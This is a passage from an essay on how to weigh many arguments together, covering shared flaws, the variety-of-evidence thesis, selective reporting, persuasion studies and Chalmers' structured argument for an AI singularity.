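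Conditionally independent signs can still be connected. Even if flu did not exist and the newspapers and the post were perfectly conditionally independent, seeing the newspapers would raise the chance of an overflowing letterbox from 17 to 45 per cent, because both are signs that she is away. This connection is harmless because it arises through the claim you are testing. Connections cause trouble when they would remain even if the claim were false.

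Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* explains why such connections are common. A claim can usually be false in several ways, and each way may account for several pieces of evidence at once. For example, "she is at home" includes being at home and well, which makes both heaps unlikely, and being at home with flu, which makes both likely. Anyone who multiplies ratios should therefore ask what else could have produced the whole set of evidence.

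### Six arguments and one flaw

A popular defence of relying on many weak arguments asks whether studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's expected earnings. It offers six reasons to think so:

- graduates in engineering, economics and similar subjects earn more
- many of the best-paid jobs need quantitative skills
- a degree in a subject full of clever students tells employers that the holder is clever
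- such subjects give students more practice at testing their beliefs against the facts
- conventional wisdom favours the claim
- the writer's contrarian friends, who enjoy attacking conventional wisdom, have never attacked this piece of it

Each reason has a respectable reply. The high earners might have done just as well with a degree in history, for example. Suppose each reply has a 50 per cent chance of defeating its argument, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all six arguments fail is then

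0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/64, or just over 1.5 per cent

This is the chance that every argument fails, not the chance that the conclusion is false. The conclusion could be true even if all six arguments were bad, and it could be false even if some were good, because a good argument of this kind only makes its conclusion more probable. If you began at even odds and each surviving argument doubled them, one survivor would raise your confidence to 67 per cent and three would raise it to 89. The defence gives a confidence of about 90 per cent, well below the 98 per cent that the calculation might seem to support.

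It also admits that the replies are not fully independent, because the worry that hard subjects produce lower grades appears in more than one of them. A little dependence of this sort can change the answer enormously. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a single flaw that would defeat all six arguments. To make the comparison fair, keep each argument's total chance of failure at 50 per cent. An argument must then fail for reasons of its own in 2/7 of the cases without the shared flaw, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. The chance of losing all six becomes

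0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)⁶ ≈ 0.3004, or about 30 per cent

which is about nineteen times as high as before. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of arguments.

| Arguments, each 50% likely to fail | All fail, no shared flaw | All fail, 30% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 30% |
| 20 | about one in a million | 30% |

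After the third argument, adding more does almost nothing to lower the chance that they all fail. Finding out whether the shared flaw exists would be far more useful, because ruling it out would cut the chance that all six fail to about one in 1,800. Even a flaw with a probability of only 5 per cent would raise that chance from 1.6 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Examining the arguments one at a time would not reveal the flaw, because each looks 50 per cent likely to fail whether or not they share an assumption. The difference appears only when you ask whether they would fail together. For example, someone might argue for a singularity with three charts showing cheaper computing, larger AI systems and better test scores. If all three trends depend on spending that cannot keep growing, they could all stop at once.

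An investor deciding whether to back a new company could easily double count the reasons in its favor. Suppose the company's sector is growing, the investor's colleagues think well of the sector, the business plan looks good, and the founders are impressive. If the sector is in a bubble, these four reasons are not independent. The bubble explains the growth, and the colleagues think well of the sector because they have failed to notice the bubble. The ideas that feed the bubble also make the plan look good, and the rush into the sector has drawn in impressive founders along with everybody else.

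Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that without a bubble each of the four signs appears 80 per cent of the time for a good company and 40 per cent for a bad one, independently of the others. Their combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a bubble, in which all four signs appear for good and bad companies alike. The investor might allow for this by marking down each sign separately, which lowers its ratio from 2 to about 1.5 and gives a total of 4.8. The correct figure is only 1.85:

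(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8⁴) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4⁴) ≈ 1.85

If half of such companies are good, seeing all four signs should also raise the investor's estimate of the chance of a bubble from 30 to 66 per cent. Seeing every good sign can therefore be a reason to doubt that the signs are reliable.

The bubble makes the four signs nearly useless as evidence, but it does not show that the company is bad, so the investor needs other evidence to decide. One practical way to test whether reasons are independent is to try to refute each one and see whether the same objection keeps working. If each reason needs a different objection, the reasons are probably close to independent.

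### When varied evidence confirms less

These examples suggest that evidence from several sources is better than evidence from one. Philosophers of science call a general version of this idea the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than similar evidence does (Hartmann and Bovens 2001, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*). John Earman once called the thesis a "truism of scientific methodology", but it turned out to have exceptions.

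In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), Bovens and Hartmann model a measuring instrument as either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives positive reports at some fixed rate whatever the truth is. Nobody knows which kind it is, so each report is evidence about the instrument as well as about the hypothesis.

For example, someone looking for a buried coin thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is under a certain spot. Their metal detector has only a 10 per cent chance of working. If it works, it beeps whenever the coin is there and never otherwise. If it is broken, it beeps at random in one test out of ten. If the detector beeps, the probability that the coin is there rises to 68 per cent.

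You can test the spot again with the same detector or borrow another from the same shop. A second beep raises the probability to 92 per cent if it comes from the same detector, but only to 82 per cent if it comes from the borrowed one. A broken detector would beep twice in a row only once in a hundred times, so two beeps from yours make it 85 per cent likely to be working. If each detector beeps once, each is only 43 per cent likely to be working.

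Let r be the chance that a source is reliable and a the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report. Bovens and Hartmann prove that two positive reports on the same point count for more when they come from one source if

(1 − r) × (1 − a) > ½

For the second-hand detectors, this product is 0.81. If r and a were both 50 per cent, it would be 0.25, and two detectors would be better than one, giving 90 per cent rather than 83 per cent.

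How much a second beep from the same detector adds depends on how broken detectors behave. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), Claveau objected to treating unreliable sources as random. Claveau instead assumed that an unreliable source has a systematic bias, so it gives the same answer every time. Suppose a tenth of broken detectors are stuck on and the rest are stuck off. A second beep from the same detector then adds no evidence, because any detector that beeped once over this spot would beep again.

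| Probability of a coin after two beeps | Same detector twice | Two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Broken detectors beep at random | 92% | 82% |
| Broken detectors are stuck | 68% | 82% |

Claveau's change rescued the thesis for comparisons between one source and two fully independent ones. But real sources are often only partly independent, like two laboratories that share a technique. When Claveau allowed for degrees of independence, more independence sometimes meant weaker support. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found that Claveau's way of measuring partial independence sometimes produces probabilities below zero. With a simpler measure, Claveau's exceptions disappear, although those that Bovens and Hartmann found remain.

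Evidence can also vary in what it is about, which Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, separate from variety in the sources. One of their worked cases involves a single informant who has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable. An unreliable informant has a one-third chance of always saying yes, and otherwise always says no. You start out 50 per cent confident in a hypothesis that has two testable consequences. Each occurs a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false.

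When the informant says that one consequence has occurred, your confidence in the hypothesis rises to 79 per cent. It falls to 67 per cent when the informant says that the other has occurred too, because even if the hypothesis is true, both would occur together only about one time in nine. Meanwhile, the probability that the informant always says yes rises from 8 per cent to 39 per cent after the first answer and 67 per cent after the second. Asking about the first consequence again would have left your confidence in the hypothesis at 79 per cent. Two independent informants of this kind, each confirming a different consequence, would have raised it to 93 per cent.

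Two consequences of a hypothesis can also share another cause. Claveau and Grenier give the example of warm years on the Canadian Prairies and in Eastern Europe, which are both signs of climate change. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can also produce both, so the second warm region adds less evidence than it would on its own. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

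Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, made the sources more like real medical trials. In their model, even a reliable trial sometimes errs, and a trial with a biased sponsor reports success too often, but not always. The thesis still has exceptions, but for a different reason. Two positive reports from one source can be especially probable when the hypothesis is true and the source is *biased*, whereas in the metal detector example they were a sign that the source was reliable. In their full paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, the thesis fails over a considerably smaller area than in the earlier models.

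The rule of thumb is still worth following, since most of the exceptions need special conditions. But besides counting sources, we also need to ask how each would behave if it were wrong. This is hard to do for arguments about a singularity, because there are no known singularities on which to test a forecaster, in the way that we can check a thermometer against a known temperature.

### Ruling out rival explanations

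Scientists often trust a result more when they can get it in several ways, and philosophers call the study of such agreement *robustness analysis*. William Wimsatt supported this trust by calculating that if n methods each have a probability p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead us is pⁿ. The same calculation gave 1.5 per cent for the six arguments about earnings, and a shared flaw would invalidate it in the same way.

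Early electron microscope images of bacteria, for instance, showed bag-shaped structures that biologists named mesosomes. The structures appeared with some methods of preparing the samples and not with others, and biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. Taking more images would not have exposed the mistake if everyone had prepared the samples in the same way.

Theorists face a similar problem with models. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying the same question with several models that simplify the world differently. If they agree despite their different falsehoods, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied that the models in Levins's procedure have to share a central assumption, which guarantees that they are *not* independent. Agreement among models also adds no observations of the world,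 and according to *Robustness Analysis*, Orzack and Sober complained that this way of confirming a result is not empirical.

Schupbach thinks philosophers have been looking for the wrong kind of variety in evidence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water under a microscope. He suspected that their unusual size and shape was responsible, but other kinds of pollen jiggled too. Other possible explanations were that pollen had a sexual drive or that living matter had a vital force. Brown then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also jiggled. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the jiggling continued. By the early twentieth century, the best explanation left was that invisible molecules in the liquid were knocking the grains about.

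These experiments were far from independent. Most used similar equipment, and any fault in it could have affected many of them at once. In Schupbach's view, they were valuable because each new experiment could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. If a vital force moved the grains, powdered stone should have stayed still, so the stone's movement had a very high likelihood ratio in favour of molecules over a vital force. Testing a tenth kind of pollen would have given a ratio of about 1, because both explanations predict that it would move.

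This is a better guide than the general advice to seek variety. To strengthen a case that already has three arguments, we should look for the most plausible way all three could be misleading, then find evidence that would come out differently if they were misleading in that way. A fourth argument from a distant field may provide such evidence, but so may a small change to the first.

Schupbach's account works less well for models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts it for cases like Brown's, where the movement of molecules can explain why stone dust jiggles. But if several computer models predict that a vaccination campaign will eradicate a disease, the campaign's future success cannot by itself explain why they predict it. One must add that the models are good enough to be right by more than luck. Harris argues that Schupbach's account does not apply when the models make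 incompatible assumptions about the real world, as models of epidemics, economies and the climate often do.

Several mathematical models of an intelligence explosion might all predict accelerating growth because they share an assumption about how research works. Their agreement would show that the result does not depend on the details in which the models differ, but it would not be evidence for the shared assumption.

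### Reasons that fit together

*Coherence*, the degree to which reasons fit together, is different from independence. Arguments that support and explain one another make a satisfying case, while unrelated ones can look haphazard. The investor's four reasons were very coherent, but they weren't independent, because one bubble had produced them all. A growing sector attracts clever founders with good plans, and experienced colleagues approve.

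Coherence is strong evidence when the reasons had a real chance of conflicting. Suppose two witnesses each recall the three digits on a getaway car's number plate. Each has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and a mistaken witness is equally likely to give any of the 999 wrong numbers. If they have never spoken and they give the same number, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, because two mistaken people would hardly ever make the same mistake. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one copied the other, the probability that they are right falls to 85 per cent, even though their statements still match.

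The connected guesses in Peirce's cipher were good evidence because any of them could have clashed with the rest. Reasons that all follow from one assumption will never clash in this way, so their agreement doesn't test the assumption.

Bovens and Hartmann considered a related fear, that the theory behind an instrument's reliability may come from "the same deceitful family" as the hypothesis we are using the instrument to test. For example, someone might measure the growth of machine intelligence with a test whose design already assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. Bovens and Hartmann found that the fear is partly justified. If the hypothesis is already probable, a positive result confirms it more strongly when the theory of the instrument is independent. If the hypothesis starts out improbable, a related theory can help, because a positive result then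 raises the probability of both, and each supports the other. This finding assumes that both start with fair probabilities, which the two sides in the singularity debate are likely to dispute.

The main strength of a list of reasons may therefore be that they are unconnected, provided each bears on the conclusion. Two of Thorstad's grounds for scepticism, the laws of physics and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, have little to do with each other, so a mistake about transistors need not imply a mistake about research. Some of Thorstad's other reasons may overlap more. An advocate would weaken such a list more by refuting an assumption that several of its items share than by complaining that the items have little in common.

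## How the reasons were gathered and how people read them

A list of reasons can mislead you even if every reason is true, relevant and independent of the others, because someone chose which reasons to include. How convincing the list feels is a separate matter. In several experiments, readers were less convinced by a strong reason and a minor one together than by the strong reason alone.

### Six good parts in a used car

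Suppose a used car has a 50 per cent chance of being sound and has twenty parts worth checking. Each part has a 60 per cent chance of being in good order if the car is sound and a 40 per cent chance if it is not, independently of the other parts. You then learn that the brakes, the clutch and four other parts are in good order. Each finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so the six together have a ratio of 1.5⁶, or 11.4. That would raise the probability that the car is sound to 92 per cent.

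This answer is right if you chose the six parts at random before anyone inspected them. But the dealer may have inspected all twenty and then told you about six good ones. At least six parts are good in 99.8 per cent of sound cars and 87.4 per cent of bad ones, so the dealer could have given you such a list for almost any car. The list's ratio is only 0.998 ÷ 0.874 = 1.14.

If the dealer mentioned every good part, the other fourteen must be faulty, and the ratio falls to 1.5⁶ ÷ 1.5¹⁴, or about 0.04.

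| How you came to hear of six good parts | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the car is sound |
|---|---|---|
| You picked six parts at random and all were good | 11.4 | 92% |
| The dealer picked six good ones out of twenty | 1.14 | 53% |
| The dealer named every good part out of twenty | 0.04 | 4% |

The same six true facts can be strong evidence for the car, almost no evidence, or strong evidence against it, depending on how they were chosen. Readers of a book about the singularity usually have to guess which of these cases applies. An author who wants charts of accelerating technologies has hundreds of technologies to choose from, and some of them will have accelerated for a while whether or not machine intelligence will. A sceptic can also find plenty of technologies that levelled off, such as passenger aircraft, whose speeds stopped rising.

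In the car example, you could correct for the dealer's selection by also hearing from a rival who wants to put you off and names every faulty part. Together the two dealers would cover all twenty parts. Selection does less harm when both sides have searched equally hard and you read both, which is one good reason to read Walsh and Thorstad after Vinge. Facts that suit neither side may still go missing, but most of those have ratios close to 1 anyway.

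### Many weak arguments or one strong one

The popular defence of weak arguments that uses the example of quantitative degrees grew out of its writer's frustration with relying on a single argument. The writer, a mathematician by training, used to look for one relatively strong argument on each difficult question, such as whether donors should give money to reduce the risks of AI, but the answers kept changing as new evidence came in. Some other people's answers held up better, and the writer gradually realized that these people were relying on many weak arguments at once, including some that had seemed hardly worth mentioning.

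A single strong argument for a quantitative degree might be that many well-paid jobs need quantitative skill, that a degree builds this skill or at least proves it to employers, and that these gains outweigh the harder work and lower grades. The writer sees two drawbacks in relying on it. A new objection to any step forces you to rethink the whole argument, and evidence that does not fit into the steps, such as conventional wisdom, is left out. The writer adds that outside mathematics and the hard sciences, arguments that look strong often turn out to be much weaker.

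The economist Robin Hanson has described a similar disagreement with another economist, Bryan Caplan. On Hanson's account, Caplan pictures reasoning as a long metal chain fixed to something solid at only one end. Further links mainly add errors, so it is best to stay close to the few intuitions we feel surest of. Hanson prefers to picture a large hammock tied with string to hundreds of leaves on invisible trees. No leaf can take much weight, but there are many of them. The picture is more apt than it first seems, because you can't tell how many of the leaves grow on the same invisible tree.

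Critics of the defence thought that weak arguments were too easy to collect. You can nearly always think of another one for the side you favour and dismiss the other side's as too weak to count, but you can't produce a rigorous argument just by wanting its conclusion to be true. The people around you make this worse. Someone who lives among Blue party supporters will hear dozens of minor arguments for the Blues and very few for the Greens. One critic suggested that this person should ignore the number of arguments and compare the best one on each side. Reading can have the same effect. After one persuasive book on low-carbohydrate diets, you may know fifteen arguments for them, all chosen by a single author.

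The writer accepted that these were real weaknesses and recommended using both methods together, listing weak arguments for and against a claim side by side and, when much is at stake, asking opponents for theirs. The writer also thought that the results of a search are evidence. If quantitative degrees did not raise earnings, more and better arguments against the claim that they do should have turned up, and readers of the defence had offered none. A critic found this hard to accept, since whether someone comes up with a weak argument for a claim seems to depend more on whether they already believe it than on whether it is true.

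Both have a point. An unsuccessful search supports a claim only if it would probably have succeeded had the claim been false. The defence had drawn plenty of comments from people happy to find fault with it, so their silence on this question was some evidence. It would have been much weaker evidence if the commenters had been friends who all agreed. Nobody in the singularity debate can use this answer, because both sides have searched and found long lists of reasons.

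The writer's most useful suggestion, which deals directly with selection, is to ask what the world would look like if the claim were true, write down four to eight independent predictions, and then check them. This is close to choosing the car's parts before anyone has looked, but it works badly if you already know how the checks will turn out. For example, anyone who now writes down "computing will get much cheaper" as a prediction of the singularity thesis knows that it has come true.

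Another reply to the defence was the suspicion behind the kitchen-sink objection, that anyone with a strong argument would have used it. To see how much this matters, suppose advocates of a true claim have a strong argument for it 60 per cent of the time, while advocates of a false claim have one that looks as strong only 10 per cent of the time. If they always use it when they have it, the absence of a strong argument has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44. Ten independent arguments with a ratio of 1.1 each would multiply the odds by 2.6, but allowing for the missing strong argument reduces that to 1.15, so the odds barely change.

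The penalty for lacking a strong argument is much smaller when nobody could be expected to have one. If advocates would have a strong argument for 5 per cent of true claims and 1 per cent of false ones, lacking one has a likelihood ratio of 0.96, and the ten weak arguments keep nearly all their weight. This is often the situation with predictions of unprecedented events. When Vinge wrote in 1993, nobody could measure how much AI was speeding up the design of better AI. As AI does more of that work, the speedup becomes easier to measure, and a lack of such measurements would count more heavily against advocates.

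A harder dispute concerned arguments that seem to fail. The defence's writer thought the physicist Roger Penrose's views about consciousness were very unlikely to be true, but gave them a little more credence than before because great physicists are often right. A critic replied that Penrose *is* wrong, and that a method which makes you more sympathetic to a wrong conclusion should worry you. This objection is too hasty, because evidence can favour a false claim. The critic's better point was that people could also produce many weak arguments against Penrose, and that the writer had not bothered to because a strong one was already available. Anyone who counts weak arguments has to look for them just as hard on the side that seems to be winning.

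### Do more arguments persuade more?

In a well-known 1984 experiment on how the number of arguments affects readers, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for requiring everyone at their university to pass an exam before graduating. According to *Petty Cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), a Japanese summary of the experiment, there were 168 students, which works out at about 21 in each of eight groups. Each student read either three or nine arguments, which were all strong or all weak, as judged in a preliminary study. The exam would start either the following year or ten years later. The students then rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

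Catapano (2023) explains in *15 reasons you should read this article!* that students who would have left before the exam was introduced were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who might have to sit the exam paid closer attention. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones.

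People with little at stake seem to follow a simple rule that longer messages are stronger. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people may learn this rule if the compelling messages they have encountered tended to be longer. The rule isn't foolish, but it gives writers who want to persuade casual readers an incentive to pad. Most people who read about the singularity have less at stake than a student facing an exam, or at least feel that they do.

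Other results fit this pattern only loosely. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), people who were told they would later have to discuss a topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. That agrees with Petty and Cacioppo if the arguments were good. But *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* used arguments of moderate quality, and raised the stakes for some students by letting them vote on their own final examination questions. Reading nine arguments instead of three made no significant difference overall.

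Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala think that offering many arguments affects persuasion in two opposite ways, because it may make someone seem more knowledgeable about the subject but also more biased. In the first of three experiments, 369 people imagined seeing an Instagram post that gave either three or nine reasons for recommending a brand of iced coffee. In the second, 374 people read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. The longer versions made the writer seem both more expert and more biased. Nine reasons led to slightly higher ratings for the coffee but no more interest in trying it, and ten reviews were no more persuasive than one on any measure.

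In a third experiment, with 969 people and between one and ten reviews, participants saw the reviewer as both more expert and more biased as soon as there was a second review. Most expected a reviewer to post only one, and on average they thought that about three would be too many. Readers expect a book about the future of AI to contain more than one argument, so its author can probably offer more before they become suspicious. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) also finds that more arguments make their source seem more expert, but describes the other effect as a stronger impression that the source is trying to persuade.

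These readers were sensible to ask about bias, since it separates the dealer's list from the random check, but the length of a list is a poor way to detect it. A dealer with twenty parts to choose from can name three good ones for practically any car, so a list of three has a ratio of almost exactly 1. Only 40 per cent of bad cars have nine good parts, compared with 94 per cent of sound ones, so a list of nine has a ratio of 2.3. If you already know that the author is being selective, the longer list is better evidence, provided the items are true and separate.

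### Adding and averaging

The arguments in Petty and Cacioppo's messages were all about equally strong, but lists of reasons for or against a singularity usually mix strong ones with weak ones. Readers could add up the strengths of the reasons, in which case a weak one helps the case a little, or average them, in which case it makes the case less convincing, just as adding warm water to hot water lowers the temperature.

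In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) tested whether people average the values of the items in a package. Some participants chose what to include in a package, while others saw one version of it and judged its value. In the first study, with 54 people, those who saw an iPod with a cover would pay $242 on average, while those who were also offered a free song would pay only $177. Yet 11 of the 12 people choosing what to offer added the song. The table shows three more of their studies.

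| Package | Participants | Without the extra | With the extra | Presenters who included the extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a five-star pool; extra: a three-star restaurant | 227 | $109 a night | $92 a night | 54 of 75 |
| $750 fine for littering; extra: two hours of community service | 141 | severity 5.8 out of 7 | 5.2 | 25 of 29 |
| $1,750 scholarship; extra: $15 for textbooks | 113 | generosity 4.3 out of 7 | 3.3 | 32 of 50 |

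The scholarship is the clearest mistake, because $1,765 is more than $1,750. The hotel is less clear, because a guest who reads only about the pool may imagine a good restaurant and then be disappointed to learn that it has three stars. Weaver and colleagues also checked whether extra information alone lowered the price people would pay. Adding a five-star restaurant did not lower it, although that check involved only about twenty people.

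Krüger and colleagues (2014) cast doubt on part of this result in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*. In the original studies, the people choosing a package had compared both versions, while the people judging it had seen only one. In three new experiments, people who could compare the two versions preferred the one with the extra, whichever role they had, while people who saw only one version were largely indifferent. The comparison therefore explains much of the gap between presenters and their audience, and a mild extra may do less harm than the original studies suggest.

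*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) tested arguments rather than products like the iPod. Participants read an invented article or post that supported a proposal with either one strong argument or the same argument after three or four weaker ones. For a swimming pool renovation, the strong argument was that a new heating system would greatly reduce energy use and air pollution. The weaker ones included better lighting and the removal of scratches from the shower tiles. Participants rated the proposal from 1 to 5. The table lists the results by how strong people judged the weaker arguments to be, also from 1 to 5.

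| Proposal | Strength of the lesser arguments | Support after the strong argument alone | Support after all the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health check for young adults, weak extras | 1.6 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Swimming pool renovation | 2.3 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| New railway route | 2.8 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Cultural centre renovation | 3.2 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Health check for young adults, moderate extras | 3.4 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

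Lesser arguments reduced support when people rated them below the middle of the scale and increased it when people rated them above. Obermaier and Koch had meant the extra arguments for the cultural centre to be weak, and noticed only afterwards that readers found them respectable. They then designed the health check experiment to test this explanation, and the results supported it. Each experiment had only 118 to 172 participants, few of whom cared much about the topics. The lesser arguments always came first, so nobody knows whether they would reduce support as much if they came last.

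Irrelevant information can weaken the effect of good evidence on people's judgments. Psychologists call this the *dilution effect*. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported it in 1981, in experiments where people predicted how someone would behave. Participants made bold predictions when they knew only that the person belonged to a relevant group, and more cautious ones when they were also given irrelevant details. For example, you might be fairly sure that a librarian owns a lot of books, but less sure after hearing the irrelevant details that he is of average height and drives a blue car.

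Later researchers have disagreed about what goes wrong. Two experiments by Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, suggest that the details matter because they make a person seem a better or worse example of the category. A cardigan might *strengthen* your prediction about the librarian. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* explains it differently, based on an experiment with product information. In ordinary conversation people mention things because they are relevant, so listeners look for relevance in whatever they hear.

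In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues asked people to judge the likelihood ratio of simple visual evidence, so each answer was right or wrong. People judged good evidence accurately when it came with irrelevant evidence, but overestimated it when it stood alone. Sanborn and colleagues think that people who see one feature guess at the features they cannot see. Similarly, readers who heard only about the swimming pool's new heating may have assumed that the rest of the work was equally worthwhile. If so, the readers whose longer list included the scratched tiles may have been the better judges.

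### Less persuasive, better supported

A list of reasons can support a conclusion more strongly than its best item does, yet persuade people less. In the earlier example, your neighbour had a 20 per cent chance of being away, and the heap of newspapers, with a ratio of 10, raised that to 71 per cent. Suppose you also notice three independent signs as weak as the closed curtains, each with a ratio of 1.1. Together with the newspapers, they give a ratio of 13.3 and a correct probability of 77 per cent. Someone who treated the four signs as a single argument of average strength would use their geometric mean, about 1.9, and arrive at 32 per cent.

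The audience's loss of confidence therefore doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. Adding a reason cannot make the conclusion less probable as long as its ratio is above 1 given the others. A worthless reason cannot do so either, if you can check the good reasons for yourself. If you can't, a bad argument may be evidence of how careful the person giving it is. Suppose a friend says that there is a heap of newspapers outside your neighbour's door and then adds, as further proof, that the doorbell light is on, as it always is. You might wonder how carefully your friend looked at the newspapers.

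In *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes a claim that people usually judge a set of arguments by its average quality, not by its total strength or its best member. Kokotajlo has seen this in conversations about how soon advanced AI will arrive. When people ask why Kokotajlo expects it soon, Kokotajlo lists several reasons, starting with the most important. Listeners steer the discussion to the first dubious reason, and if they remain unconvinced by it, they reject the whole set. Kokotajlo suspects that stopping after two reasons would have worked better.

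Several readers of the post doubted that these listeners were averaging. One suggested that people add arguments up but stop listening if the total falls below some level of plausibility. Another thought they were just nitpicking, because pointing out a flaw contributes more to a conversation than broadly agreeing. A third saw no reason why someone already convinced by a strong argument should change their mind on hearing a weak one. Another objection was that one shouldn't judge arguments by their total, average or best at all, but should break them down into the evidence they rest on, remove duplicates, and update on the rest.

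That last reply is right about how people should judge a list, but it doesn't show how they actually do. If people stop listening, weak arguments should do most harm at the beginning, before people have taken in the strong one. Averaging does not predict this. Obermaier and Koch put the weak arguments first every time, so their results fit either explanation. Kokotajlo starts with the strongest reasons and still loses people, which favours averaging, although a speaker's memory of some conversations is weak evidence.

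The claim that Kokotajlo quotes also suggests how a thesis can lose credibility as it becomes popular. When a complicated thesis turns into a social movement, many more people argue for it, and the average quality of their arguments falls. If audiences judge by that average, the thesis's opponents will come to seem more reasonable, even though the best arguments for it are as good as before. A reader who has met the singularity mostly through enthusiasts on the internet may have learned more about the enthusiasts than about the thesis, and the same applies to a reader who knows the sceptics only from their worst newspaper columns.

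The experiments by Krüger and colleagues suggest a way for readers to catch themselves averaging. People valued the extra item when they saw the package both with and without it. You can do the same with a list of arguments by crossing out the weakest one and asking whether the conclusion now deserves more confidence. If you think it does, there should be a reason, such as a fact in that argument that counts against the conclusion, or a mistake that makes you doubt the author's other claims. If you can't find such a reason, the weak argument was probably only making the list look bad.

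## The case for a singularity, premise by premise

In a convergent argument, each reason supports the conclusion independently, so a useful test is to cross out the weakest and judge the rest. If the premises are linked, crossing out any one makes the whole argument fail. The case for a singularity contains both structures, so we need to know which reasons support which step before we can judge its strength.

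*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the most carefully structured version of the argument. I. J. Good had argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones. Chalmers turned this into numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

### Three linked steps

The argument uses three levels of machine. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human, and *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The steps are:

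1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These timescales are more cautious than those of other advocates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, a view that now looks too cautious.

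Each step also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban or a lack of interest. If designing better machines turned out to be too hard, one of the premises would be false, so that difficulty doesn't count as a defeater. If it did, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

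The three premises are linked, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the equivalence premise has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the extension premise 90 per cent if there is AI, and the amplification premise 50 per cent if there is AI+. The conclusion then has a probability of

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43

This is the chance of superintelligence if no defeater prevents it. To forecast what will happen, you have to multiply again by the chance that none does. If that chance is 80 per cent, the result falls to 34 per cent.

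The extra factor matters because Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents a singularity, it will most likely be that people, or the machines themselves, do not want one. Vinge's point about competition is relevant here. When Chalmers raised the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the government would not block such research, because a foreign power would then get there first.

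This conclusion also doesn't establish the singularity thesis, because superintelligence could arrive after decades of steady improvement, without any acceleration. For growth to accelerate, the gains must get bigger or the generations must get shorter. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument gives a reason to expect shorter generations. If researchers who are themselves computer programs need two years of work to double the speed of computers, each doubling halves the time the next one takes, which gives the hyperbolic growth described earlier.

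In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity, but distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, because making a mind faster does not make it more intelligent. If everything in a simulated world sped up equally, its inhabitants might not notice any change.

### Several routes to human-level AI

Several convergent arguments support the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation of it would be AI. *Brain emulation* means simulating a brain on a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers adds that AI might come from machine learning or, less probably, from direct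 programming.

Some philosophers object that a machine could behave like a person and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. A machine with superhuman behaviour would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

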